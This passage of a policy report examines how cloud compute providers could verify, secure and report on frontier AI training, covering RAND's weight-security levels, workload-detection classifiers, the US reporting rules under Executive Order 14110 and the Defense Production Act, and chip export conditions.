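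Providers acting as enforcers can suspend a customer's account, slow it down or limit its size. They generally cannot pick out and stop one forbidden model among the customer's jobs without looking at the customer's code or data. Heim and colleagues also wanted clear rules on when a provider must act, and a way for customers to appeal.

They found that US policy in early 2024 covered record keeping better than the other roles. Executive Order 14110 had called for reports on large clusters and on foreign customers' training runs. It also required developers to report their own large runs and safety test results, but assigned no one to check those reports. The planned power to cut off foreign attackers would not have required a provider to stop a foreign customer from training a model that might later prove dangerous. The order's revocation in January 2025 ended the required developer reports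 that providers were supposed to help verify.

Heim and colleagues also wanted the government to supervise the providers through spot checks and possibly licenses. A provider that screens its own customers has a commercial reason to be lenient with the largest ones.

### How providers and customers divide security

The case for a legal security duty is that when a model is stolen, the developer loses its investment, but the public bears much of the risk that criminals or a hostile state will misuse the model. Heim and colleagues pointed out that data centers already have to take special precautions with health records and arms-related data. They proposed stronger standards for any provider with enough computing power to train a frontier model.

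A security standard for compute providers has to fit the existing division of responsibility. The provider protects the building and hardware, destroys old equipment safely, and keeps customers separate from one another, while the customer controls its own staff and data. Many providers offer tools such as encrypted storage and access controls, but customers have to set them up properly. A large provider can spread the cost of good security over many customers, most of whom could not match it alone.

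Some losses happen entirely on the customer's side. According to the newsletter *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorized group reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026 through access that a contractor had received. Better data center security would not have helped. Research ideas are even harder for a provider to protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to steal the techniques behind advanced AI, and notes that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of these techniques.

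### RAND's five security levels

A law that told providers to keep models "secure" would need to specify which attackers they must guard against. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the research organization RAND (2024), describes five levels of security, each designed to stop more capable attackers than the one below it. The report draws on interviews with 32 experts and lists 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins.

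| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, basic staff training |
| 2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights stored only on servers, guarded data centers, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Tighter access to weights, software that makes copying difficult, searches for hidden devices |
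| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

The levels are cumulative, so a company at level 4 has also put the measures for levels 1 to 3 in place. Level 3 has two independent layers of defense, level 4 has four, and level 5 has eight.

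Level 3 is the first to address insiders. RAND left them out of level 2 even though it considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. At level 3, the company gives fewer people access to the weights and requires several people to approve sensitive actions. Employees use the model through software that lets them run it but makes copying it difficult. Some of the experts thought the weights could not be safe unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

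That decision belongs mainly to the developer, but a provider's technicians are insiders too. Confidential computing, which level 4 requires, reduces the need to trust them. The chip keeps the weights encrypted whenever they leave its protected area, so someone who controls the rest of the machine cannot read them.

Limits on outgoing data take advantage of the size of the weights. Assume that a model's weights take up 2 terabytes and that the hardware lets only 1 megabyte per second leave the protected machines:

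2 × 10^12 bytes ÷ 10^6 bytes per second = 2 × 10^6 seconds, or about 23 days

A thief would have to go unnoticed for more than three weeks. Text takes up much less space, so if each conversation produces 200 bytes per second, the same limit allows 5,000 conversations at once. A service with millions of simultaneous users would need a much higher limit or many separate groups of machines, each of which would be another target. RAND's experts were also divided on these limits. Some considered them extremely useful, while others expected them to fail or to seriously harm legitimate use.

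The levels measure protection against theft, and RAND deliberately left sabotage and outages out of its study. This matters for any duty also meant to protect critical infrastructure. At level 5, security takes priority over keeping the service running, so engineers could not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix an urgent fault. By contrast, the American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) treats interruptions at data centers as a danger to vital national functions. A hospital that relied on a model would probably worry more about an outage than about a stolen copy. A law requiring level 5 could therefore make such services less dependable unless it also set standards for backup and repair.

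### How far the industry has come

The available estimates cover AI developers, not the cloud companies that host their models. In the talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart, who helps lead an industry effort on level 5, estimated that most frontier developers were finishing level 2 or moving into level 3, with a few starting on parts of level 4. She stressed that companies do not publish this information. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts developers at roughly level 3.

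By both estimates, developers are vulnerable to attacks by governments. According to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, researchers told investigators that security at frontier labs had improved somewhat but remained "completely inadequate to withstand nation state attacks." There is less evidence about cloud companies. Those that hold the most sensitive federal data must meet FedRAMP's "High" standard, but that is only one of dozens of items on RAND's list for level 4.

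Some developers have tied their own safety policies to these levels. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy, which sets security "generally aligned with RAND SL 2" for models that could help people build weapons of mass destruction. For models that could automate AI research, the same developer recommends level 4 but says the whole field must adopt it. This supports the case for a common legal duty, because companies will hesitate to slow their work for security if their rivals do not. New America's *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) prefers the softer approach of giving data center operators government incentives to meet technical standards.

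In 2024, RAND wrote that achieving level 5 was "currently not possible." But RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that companies can build level 5 data centers that only run finished models, using proven technology, including strict separation between parts of the system and links that carry data in only one direction.

Training is harder to protect because developers constantly change the code and move large amounts of data. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of requirements meant to make level 5 possible by 2028 or 2029. Contributors included security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI. The draft would keep the weights in isolated enclosures, each within a single building, and staff would have to carry large transfers between enclosures on encrypted drives. This might prevent developers from spreading one training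 run across several sites.

The draft also identifies problems that a cloud company cannot solve alone. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a separate processor for part of their protection, and chip makers' security claims exclude physical attacks. Private background checks may not be thorough enough to find foreign agents, so companies might need the government's help or new legal authority to vet their staff. Because chips and buildings take years to design, a law that immediately required level 5 for training would depend on equipment that providers cannot yet buy. Lawmakers could more realistically require level 3 soon and set later dates for the higher levels.

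### What a provider can infer without reading customer data

Training and everyday use run on the same chips, but training takes more computation. To answer a question, a model runs its calculations forward once for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. In training, the chips also work backward through the model to calculate how to adjust its weights, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward step. Rahman and Tajdari therefore calculate that training uses about three times as much energy as everyday use for the same amount of text.

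The chips in a large training run also have to exchange results constantly, which produces a steady load and regular bursts of traffic inside the cluster, with little traffic to the internet. A model that serves the public receives questions and sends answers all day, and its load rises and falls with demand.

| What the provider can measure | What it suggests | Where the inference fails |
|---|---|---|
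| Chip-hours | The most computation the customer could have used | The customer may have run many jobs or left chips idle |
| Number of chips and speed of their links | Whether one very large run was possible | The same cluster can serve a finished model |
| Power use | How busy the chips were and whether the load was steady | Power does not rise in proportion to computation |
| Traffic between machines | Which machines worked together | The patterns change as developers adopt new methods |
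| Traffic to the internet | Whether the model was serving outside users | A company may use its model only inside the cluster |

Heim and colleagues distinguished an estimate based on what the customer rented from one based on what the hardware did. Suppose a customer rents 20,000 chips for 60 days, and each has a top speed of 10^15 FLOP per second. The rental allows at most:

20,000 chips × 60 days × 86,400 seconds × 10^15 FLOP per second ≈ 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP

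If the provider's logs showed that only half the chips worked together on one job, for 30 days at 40% of their top speed, that job would have used about 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the first figure. An estimate based on the invoice alone would have put the customer above the 10^26 threshold in the 2023 order, even though the customer's largest run was far below it.

Even a good estimate of how much computation a customer used is a weak indicator of danger, and it may not correspond to a single model. Development involves failed runs and experiments, and Egan and Heim warned that a customer's total use could be two to four times the computation that went into the finished model.

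Research in 2026 has strengthened the case that providers can recognize training itself. Rahman and Tajdari tested their classifier on types of chip missing from its training data, and it was right every time on eight of the nine. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* tested four ways of disguising training as ordinary use. The detector caught at least 99% of the training in three of the four, although it had not seen the disguise before.

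However, keeping the classifier secret seems to matter a great deal. When Rahman and Tajdari gave an imaginary evader a working copy to study, it escaped detection up to 94% of the time. Retraining on those attempts restored detection of the same tricks, but new ones still had some success. A provider would have to keep updating its classifier, protect it from customers, and decide how many false alarms to accept. Rahman and Tajdari note that a regulator would want to catch every hidden run, while a provider would rather avoid accusing paying customers.

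### Splitting the work and owning the chips

A developer could try to stay below a threshold by dividing one training run among several providers. Heim and colleagues replied that a new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much computation as the last. If the threshold is just above the current generation, the developer would need more than ten providers, and few companies have enough suitable chips. This argument is much weaker for smaller increases in computation, since a run of twice the threshold would need only three providers. Heim and colleagues therefore also wanted providers to monitor how fast customers used computing power, so that one working at the pace of a frontier run would attract attention even if it left before reaching the threshold.

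To link the parts of a training run split among providers, the providers would have to compare customer lists, which competition law may restrict between rivals. Egan and Heim proposed official guidance on what the law allows and a cryptographic method that reveals only the entries two lists share. Seferis and Fist argued in 2025 that split runs are detectable, but Rahman and Tajdari explain that this argument depends on each provider recognizing the training on its own machines. Rahman and Tajdari's results make that assumption more plausible, since their classifier caught at least 99.6% of disguised training that used several chips in one machine. They did not test a run split among companies.

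The objection that some AI developers own their chips has grown stronger. A provider is useful to a regulator because it is independent of the customer, and that independence disappears when Google or Meta trains a model on its own machines. Heim and colleagues responded by proposing inspections, whistleblower protections and possibly licenses. These duties would fall on the developer, and the government would have to do the checking that an outside cloud company might otherwise do.

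Owners are also harder to monitor than tenants, who control only their own software and cannot easily falsify a chip's readings. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that a regulator could trust an owner's readings only if the chips protected their sensors from tampering, signed the data and confirmed that the monitoring program was genuine. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) explores avoiding this problem by measuring a whole data center's power use with a meter outside the chips, but the evidence so far comes from simulated power use.

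### Competition and confidentiality

Some providers compete with their customers. Google, for example, rents chips to Anthropic while developing rival models. Under these proposals, Google could learn when Anthropic planned its next large training run, how big the run would be and what it was for. Google might also have to decide whether to report Anthropic or suspend its service.

Heim and colleagues expected the rules to have a limited effect on competition because they would cover only a few large customers and providers. They were more concerned that close partners might help each other hide violations, and suggested rules to keep providers independent enough of their customers. Concern about providers that compete with their customers has grown since then, because SpaceX now also rents chips to rival AI developers. Developers could keep some information from these providers by sending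 sensitive declarations directly to a regulator, but a provider will always know how many chips its customer has rented.

Confidentiality is now a weaker objection to simple checks but still a serious one to detailed checks. The 2026 classifiers did not need a customer's data or code. Confirming that a developer had run a particular safety test would require much more information and would conflict with the provider's role as securer, because confidential computing protects the weights by hiding the customer's activity from the provider. Chips that can certify a single fact would ease this conflict, and Heim and colleagues considered them promising but unproven.

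### When the size of a training run is a poor guide to risk

Better methods let developers reach the same ability with less computation. If the amount needed halved every year, a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train in 2023 would take 1.25 × 10^25 in 2026, well below an unchanged threshold. Egan and Heim expected this and wanted officials to adjust the threshold, but each reduction would cover more customers with no connection to frontier AI. A high threshold can still identify whoever trains the largest models, but it is much less useful for keeping dangerous abilities from developers who follow a few years later.

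The objection that has probably grown most concerns the computing power a model uses after training, which Egan and Heim left out of their plan. Since then, developers have made models much better at difficult problems by letting them work longer on each answer, without additional training. A company can also run large numbers of AI agents inside its own network. Thiergart and colleagues designed their security standard primarily for developers that are close to automating AI research in this way.

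Heim and colleagues had suggested additional thresholds based on how widely a company uses a model, how independently the model acts and what it can reach outside the data center. A provider can measure the total computing power involved but usually cannot see what the model is doing. The new classifiers offer little help because they are built to detect training. If a customer ran a dangerous model on 100,000 chips, an accurate classifier would show only that the customer was not training one.

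Small models and those that anyone can download are the hardest to cover. RAND points out that guarding particular copies of a model has no value once its developer has published the weights. Capable models can also run on little hardware. Rahman and Tajdari ran the Chinese company DeepSeek's large open models V3 and R1 on machines with no more than eight data center chips. Egan and Heim accepted that some less advanced models could help people develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks, but left those risks to other safeguards. To reach a customer renting eight chips, the government would have to extend identity checks to ordinary cloud accounts, as Commerce proposed to do for foreigners.

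## Reporting large computing clusters, 2023 to January 2025

The identity checks Commerce proposed in 2024 could apply only to foreign customers, and Heim and colleagues thought a full scheme for American developers would need a new law. But the Biden administration used an existing statute, the Defense Production Act (DPA), to collect information from American companies, and in early 2024 some AI developers came under a binding duty to report.

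### What Executive Order 14110 required

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023 (Federal Register, 2023). Most of the order directed agencies to write guidelines, test models and study risks. Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from model developers and from owners of large computing clusters.

The developers were companies building, or showing an intent to build, "dual-use foundation models." These are broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The companies had to report on an ongoing basis:

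- their current and planned training, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model weights, and how the company guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for a model's flaws, and what the company did to meet safety goals

The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report any results they had on a few named dangers, such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons, discover software flaws, or copy itself.

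The cluster duty applied to companies, individuals and organizations that acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster." They had to report the cluster's existence, location and computing power. This was the part of the order that applied to American cloud companies' domestic business, since a company that rents out a cluster possesses it whether or not it trains models. The report did not include customers' names. A separate clause covered foreign customers' training runs.

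The order also addressed critical infrastructure, but those duties would have fallen on the operators of power plants, banks and hospitals. The Secretary of Homeland Security had 180 days to add AI risk guidance to the security guidelines for those operators. White House officials then had another 240 days to coordinate steps toward making the guidelines mandatory. If the Secretary had used the full 180 days, the second deadline would have been December 23, 2024, four weeks before President Biden left office.

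### The interim thresholds

The order told the Secretary to define which models and clusters were large enough to report, and set these thresholds until then:

| What had to be reported | Interim threshold |
|---|---|
| A model | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations in training |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations in training |
| A cluster | Machines in a single data center, connected by networking of over 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI |

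The machines had to be "transitively connected," which means that two machines count as linked if a chain of fast connections joins them.

To turn the cluster threshold into a number of chips, take Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip when the order appeared. Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* cites Nvidia's data sheet, which gives a top speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers:

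10^20 ÷ (1.979 × 10^15) ≈ 50,500 chips

That figure depends on a shortcut called sparsity. If half of a model's numbers are zero in a regular pattern, the chip can skip the calculations that involve them, and the data sheet counts the skipped operations as if the chip had done them. Without sparsity, the chip runs at about half that speed, so it takes about twice as many chips to reach the threshold.

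Numerical precision matters just as much. A chip that uses 8 bits for each number instead of 16 moves less data and does simpler multiplications. The H100 runs roughly twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

| Length of the numbers | Sparsity counted? | H100 chips needed for 10^20 operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | No | About 101,000 |
| 16 bits | Yes | About 50,500 |
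| 8 bits | No | About 50,500 |
| 8 bits | Yes | About 25,300 |

The order did not specify which numerical precision to use or whether to assume sparsity. A company with 60,000 H100s was therefore above the threshold on three of these counts and below it on the fourth, which used 16 bits without sparsity. An official who took "theoretical maximum" literally would have used the fastest format in which the chip can train a model, but the company's lawyers would presumably have preferred the fourth count.

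Even by the lawyers' count, a cluster at the threshold had about 100,000 chips, the number that reached 10^26 operations in 29 days in the earlier example. A cluster half that size would take 58 days, which is still practical for a training run. The cluster reporting requirement would therefore have missed some clusters able to train a reportable model, and the government would have learned of training runs on them only from the developer.

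### The proposal of September 2024

On September 11, 2024, BIS proposed a rule that would require these reports quarterly. The notice (Federal Register, 2024) applied to "covered U.S. persons," meaning citizens, permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and organizations formed under US law, including their foreign branches. Universities and research centers counted as companies. BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, all well funded, and that they would spend a combined 5,000 hours a year on the reports.

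BIS kept the threshold of 10^20 operations per second but changed the rest of the cluster test. It raised the networking speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, excluded gains from sparsity, and dropped the requirement that the machines be in one data center. The last change would have stopped a company from avoiding a report by splitting its chips between two neighboring buildings joined by a fast link. BIS also specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations, so companies could not halve their totals by counting it as one. It still did not specify the numerical precision, so an owner of H100s could put the threshold at either 50,500 or 101,000 chips.

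The proposal also changed the test for models, perhaps unintentionally. The order had counted all the computing used to train a model, but the proposal counted the computing in each "training run." If a developer used 8 × 10^25 operations for a model's initial training and 4 × 10^25 to refine it afterwards, the total would exceed 10^26, but neither stage would on its own. BIS defined training to include both stages but did not say whether a developer had to add them together.

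A company had to notify BIS if it was carrying out such a run or acquiring such a cluster, or planned to do so within six months. Notifications were due on the 15th of January, April, July and October. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to complete an answer BIS found incomplete, and seven days to clarify an answer. After reporting, a company would have to either report something new or confirm that it had nothing new to report in each of the next seven quarters.

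The quarterly schedule would have worked well for clusters, which take years to plan and build, but less well for training runs on chips that a developer already had. A developer that decided on April 10 to start a large run in September would have had to notify BIS by April 15, since that notification covered plans up to October 15, and BIS could have had answers to its questions by early summer. If it had instead decided on April 20 and started on May 1, the notification would not have been due until July 15, after a 29-day run had ended.

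BIS's proposal also did not define "acquiring" or "coming into possession," so it was unclear whether a developer that rented an entire cluster from a cloud company would have to report it as well as the cloud company.

In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, Omaar (2024) objected to any use of computing thresholds, arguing that computation is a poor measure of danger. BIS planned to update the thresholds as technology advanced, which addresses growth in computing power but not this objection. That growth has been fast. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone had computing power about 17 times the cluster threshold at the end of 2025, counting 16-bit operations without sparsity.

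### Reporting security measures without having to adopt them

Every follow-up from BIS had to cover a developer's physical and cybersecurity protections for training and its measures to protect model weights. But neither the order nor the proposal set a minimum level of protection. A developer could have reported that all its employees could copy the weights and still have complied in full. The proposal would have given BIS no power to make the developer fix the problem or to delay its training run.

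Under a security standard such as RAND's level 3, the same developer would have had to restrict access to comply. Under a reporting duty, officials only learn about the weakness. The duty might still lead a company to improve its security, since few executives would want to describe poor protections to a federal agency, and lying to the agency is a crime. But the pressure would come only from officials, because the DPA generally forbids publishing the answers, so customers, investors and rival developers would not learn which companies had weak security.

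According to BIS, the government would use the answers to decide which models were secure enough for defense products and whether it needed to take further action. A developer that wanted defense contracts therefore had a commercial reason to show that its models were secure.

BIS also directed its security questions mostly at developers, even though a cloud company may guard the building where the weights are stored. BIS explained that cluster owners would face the questions about training, weights and safety tests only to the extent that they also developed dual-use models. A cloud company that only rented out its cluster had to disclose the cluster's location and capacity. BIS could perhaps have asked such a company about its security under a general heading for risks to national security, but it did not say in the notice that it would.

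The DPA authorizes the government to inspect records and premises and to take sworn testimony, which would have let it check companies' answers. BIS proposed neither inspections nor testimony, so it would have relied on what companies wrote.

The fines were small for companies of this size. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) puts the maximum for refusing to provide information at $10,000. The statute also allows up to a year in prison for willful violations, which might deter executives more. A cloud company that broke the proposed identity rules could have been fined twice the value of the transaction.

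### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the DPA in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the president direct industry toward military needs. Title I lets the president require companies to put government orders first. Title III lets the president use loans, purchases and other incentives to expand production. Title VII lets the president collect information, which is the power President Biden used.

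The government based its argument on the text of the act, which lets the president obtain information from "any person as may be necessary or appropriate, in his discretion," to administer the act, "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise." This authority expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. The act's broad definition of national defense includes protecting and restoring critical infrastructure, as the Congressional Research Service notes.

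BIS then had to connect AI with defense production. In the Federal Register notice, it pointed out that manufacturers already used AI in military aircraft, signals intelligence equipment and cybersecurity software, and argued that they would need the most capable models to keep up with foreign competitors. BIS said the government therefore needed to know how many companies could build such models, whether the models were reliable enough for weapons and other equipment, and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. The government also needed to prepare for adversaries who might use similar models to develop weapons, according to BIS.

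Critics replied that presidents had historically used the Defense Production Act to get things made. A contributor to The Hill contrasted its usual purposes, such as priority orders and loans to manufacturers, with President Biden's "overreaching regulatory scheme without any input from Congress." A lawmaker opening a U.S. House hearing argued that Congress "wisely has not authorized" the administration to regulate AI differently from other technologies. National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* called the AI reporting requirement an overreach and urged Congress to reconsider the act.

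Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023) reported that Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, considered the president inconsistent for using emergency powers to get information from AI developers but not to speed up environmental permits for chip factories. By January 2024, technology lobbyists and conservative activists had joined Republican lawmakers in a campaign against the reporting requirement, according to AllSides' *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden’s AI order* (2024). The administration replied that AI's threat to national security justified using the Defense Production Act.

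Some of the order's defenders thought the president had to act because Congress would not. The Washington Times (2024) quoted Representative Gerry Connolly, a Virginia Democrat, who told a hearing that "this is not a serious Congress" and that the president therefore had an obligation to address AI. Inaction by Congress does not give the president a power, so this argument is weak legally, though it may be good politically. The administration's better argument was that Congress had already acted in 1950, when it wrote the information power in very broad terms.

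That answer seems strong for a survey. As Lawfare points out, the order relied on Title VII and not on the much more forceful powers of Title I, though several critics treated it as if it directed production or set rules for AI models. BIS also regularly uses the same power to survey American industries about employment, finances, supply chains and research. Asking a dozen companies about their largest models and computers is not very different.

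The case is weaker for some of the questions and for the schedule. A test of whether a model can copy itself gives the government a lot of information about whether the model is safe for the public, which was the order's declared subject, but little about the supply of defense goods unless the government plans to buy that model. Quarterly reports with no end date also look more like supervision than an industry study, although the act lets the president require reports and does not limit them to a single occasion. Morrison Foerster considered it an open question whether the disclosures fit the act, and no court ruled on it before the order was revoked.

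Even on the government's reading, the information provision allowed BIS only to collect information. BIS could not have used it to require a cloud company to encrypt model weights, vet its technicians or turn away a customer.

### What companies reported before the revocation

Soon after the order came out, Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) named OpenAI, Microsoft and Google among the companies that would have to disclose information about future large models. On January 26, 2024, two days before the order's deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop dual-use foundation models. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo described the plan at a Hoover Institution event at Stanford. According to Akin's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024),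 the survey was meant to collect information on the computing power used, ownership of the data going into the models, and safety testing.

BIS later confirmed that it had collected information in response. It did not say which companies answered or what they reported, and the DPA's confidentiality rule makes it unlikely that the public will find out. It is also unclear how many cluster owners took part. BIS described the survey as going to model developers, so a cloud company that only rented out its chips may not have received it.

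Companies that received the survey had to answer it because BIS was using a power that Congress had granted. The proposed identity checks were never binding.

The quarterly reports never began. Comments on the proposal closed on October 11, 2024, and BIS had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), based on a copy from November 2024, lists the rule as proposed.

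The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports, the interim thresholds, and the plan to make AI guidelines mandatory for critical infrastructure, but it did not change the DPA. Executive Order 13603 of 2012 had already given the Department of Commerce authority to use the DPA's information power, and BIS cited that order alongside Executive Order 14110. In principle, Commerce could therefore send AI developers and cloud companies another survey without a new presidential order on AI. BIS still surveys other industries. In November 2026, Newsroom America carried an announcement that BIS and the Pentagon would survey about 500 manufacturing entities on obstacles to 3D printing for defense.

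But most of the DPA expires unless Congress renews it, and the act lapsed in October and November 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists the few provisions that do not expire, and the information power is not among them. In December 2025 Congress extended the act to September 30, 2026. The next extension, set out in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moved the date by only ten weeks, to December 11. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026) reported that this extension was part of a stopgap funding law that took effect on September 2.

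A House bill, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026, would extend the act to September 2031 and raise the maximum fine for withholding information from $10,000 to $100,000. It would also create a committee on emerging technology to study how AI and other fields affect national defense. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April 2026, but as of mid-August the Senate had no companion bill. Unless Congress passes another extension, the government's power under the DPA to demand this information from American AI developers and cluster owners will expire on December 11, 2026.

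## Security conditions on exported chips and federal land, 2024 to 2025

The Defense Production Act let BIS ask American companies how they protected their models, but BIS could not use it to require them to improve that protection. In late 2024 and January 2025, the Biden administration instead attached security requirements to advanced American chips, which data center operators abroad wanted, and to sites with enough land and electricity, which AI companies at home wanted. In return for either, an operator would accept duties that no general law imposed on it.

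### Chips for approved data centers

Exporters need a BIS license to ship advanced AI chips to many countries. BIS imposed this requirement for China in October 2022 and extended it a year later to several dozen other countries, including the Gulf states. The Validated End User program lets BIS approve a trusted customer once, after which exporters can ship to it without individual licenses. The program had covered only companies in China and India. On October 2, 2024, BIS opened it to data centers in any country where the chips needed a license, except those under US arms embargoes, such as China. BIS's announcement, *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024), listed "high standards for physical and cybersecurity" as one of the aims.

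According to the Federal Register notice, an applicant had to give BIS:

- a list of its current and potential customers, unless a law prevented it
- an account of its ties to governments, militaries and companies on the Entity List
- a description of the security at each site and of the rules on which employees could enter or log in
- its plans for cybersecurity, personnel security, monitoring and responding to incidents
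- an estimate of how much computing each intended use required
- a plan to keep Chinese equipment and suppliers out of the data center

A cloud provider also had to explain how it managed its tenants' identities and access.

These were disclosures, and the binding duties came in the approval letter. BIS could require the operator to maintain particular safeguards, exclude people working for organizations or countries of concern, and limit the computing power it supplied to them. BIS planned to fit the conditions to the risk at each site, so the notice set no common minimum, and two approved data centers could have had quite different duties.

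According to BIS, a committee from the Departments of State, Defense, Energy and Commerce, chaired by Commerce, decides on applications. It also considers whether the host country's government has given assurances that the chips will be safe there. An approved operator must report to BIS every six months on its stock of chips, its customers and what each customer uses the computing for, and must let US officials inspect its records and premises. BIS would have learned much more from these reports than from the quarterly reports it planned for American clusters, which left out customers' names.

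BIS can suspend or revoke the approval of an operator that breaks the conditions. Violations also fall under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which allows up to 20 years in prison and fines of up to $1 million for willful offenses. The maximum civil penalty is $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For 10,000 chips at an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would be $600 million. American officials might struggle to collect that much from a foreign company, but they can stop it from buying more chips. Loss of export privileges is another possible penalty for breaking export controls, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

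An unsuccessful applicant lost nothing, because exporters could still seek individual licenses to supply it. BIS expected about ten applications.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

Three months later, BIS applied the same idea worldwide in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule appeared on January 15, 2025, five days before President Biden left office. This interim final rule took effect immediately but gave companies until May 15 to comply. It required a license to send advanced chips, or the weights of the most advanced models, to any country, with some exceptions.

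BIS reasoned that even exporting to a trustworthy buyer in an allied country increases the risk of theft. But American developers needed data centers abroad to serve foreign customers well, and a ban would have kept the benefits of AI from people who posed no threat. The exceptions therefore depended on the buyer's country, the amount of computing power and the buyer's security.

| Where the buyer was based | Access to advanced chips |
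|---|---|
| 18 listed partners, including Japan, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan | Generally no license, once the buyer had certified that it would follow BIS's terms |
| Most other countries, including Poland, Portugal, India and Israel | Small orders with only a notice to BIS, larger ones by license within a national allocation, and more for validated companies |
| Macau and countries under US arms embargoes, including China | The existing strict controls |

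BIS measured the limits in total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it uses. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second without the sparsity shortcut, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The allocation for each country in the middle group was 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027:

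790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 chips

A company could also buy about 1,700 H100s a year under the exception for small orders.

BIS intended the allocation to allow training any model "short of the frontier." But 50,000 chips at the speed assumed earlier in this report would perform 10^26 FLOP in about 58 days. A country that put its whole allocation into one cluster could have trained a model as large as those BIS wanted to control. The limit would have worked only if several buyers shared the chips or the frontier had moved well beyond 10^26 FLOP.

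BIS offered two kinds of validated status to companies that wanted more chips. Universal status was for companies from the United States and the 18 partners. It covered data centers in many countries under one approval, but the company had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in those 19 countries and no more than 7% in any other single country. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States. National status was for companies from other countries, except countries of concern, and covered one country at a time. It allowed a company the equivalent of about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027.

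In return, validated companies had to meet a common security baseline, which the 2024 program had lacked. BIS built it on FedRAMP's "High" standard, which contains roughly 400 requirements, such as:

- controlling and monitoring entry to the building, and keeping records of visitors
- requiring multifactor login, encrypting stored data and reporting security incidents
- screening staff before giving them access, and ending that access when they leave

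BIS gave companies until January 15, 2026, to meet the requirements in three of its own security paragraphs. The FedRAMP High baseline would probably have stopped most criminals but not the best state hackers, since it falls well short of RAND's fourth security level.

### Model weights and remote access

The Diffusion Rule was also the first export rule to control model weights. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, unless their developers had published the weights. BIS worried more about weights than about chips because a thief can copy weights and send them anywhere instantly. A developer that wanted to keep a covered model in a foreign data center needed either a license or an exception with security conditions. Under Executive Order 14110, developers had only reported how they protected their weights. The Diffusion Rule did not cover weights kept in the United States,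 even if they were poorly guarded.

BIS placed no new limits on people who used a model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. These users receive answers but not the model's weights. Renting raw computing power was different, because a customer could use it to train a new model.

Suppose Tejo Labs, the fictional Lisbon company that wanted 120,000 chips for a run of about 1.24 × 10^26 FLOP, had tried to rent them from a cloud company in Spain that bought its chips under the exception for listed partners. To use that exception, the Spanish company had to certify that it would not rent any company based outside the listed countries enough computing to train a covered model unless BIS agreed. Portugal was not on the list, so the Spanish company would have needed BIS's permission. Under the cloud proposal of January 2024,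 an American provider would only have had to report the same contract. If Tejo Labs had trained the model in Texas instead, sending the finished weights to Lisbon would have been an export that required a license.

BIS would have enforced these conditions through paperwork at first. The exporter had to collect the buyer's certification and send it to BIS before the first shipment, and BIS could then compare it with later reports and inspections. A false certification or an unlicensed shipment carried the same ECRA penalties as a breach of the 2024 program, and a validated company could lose its status.

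### Leases on federal land

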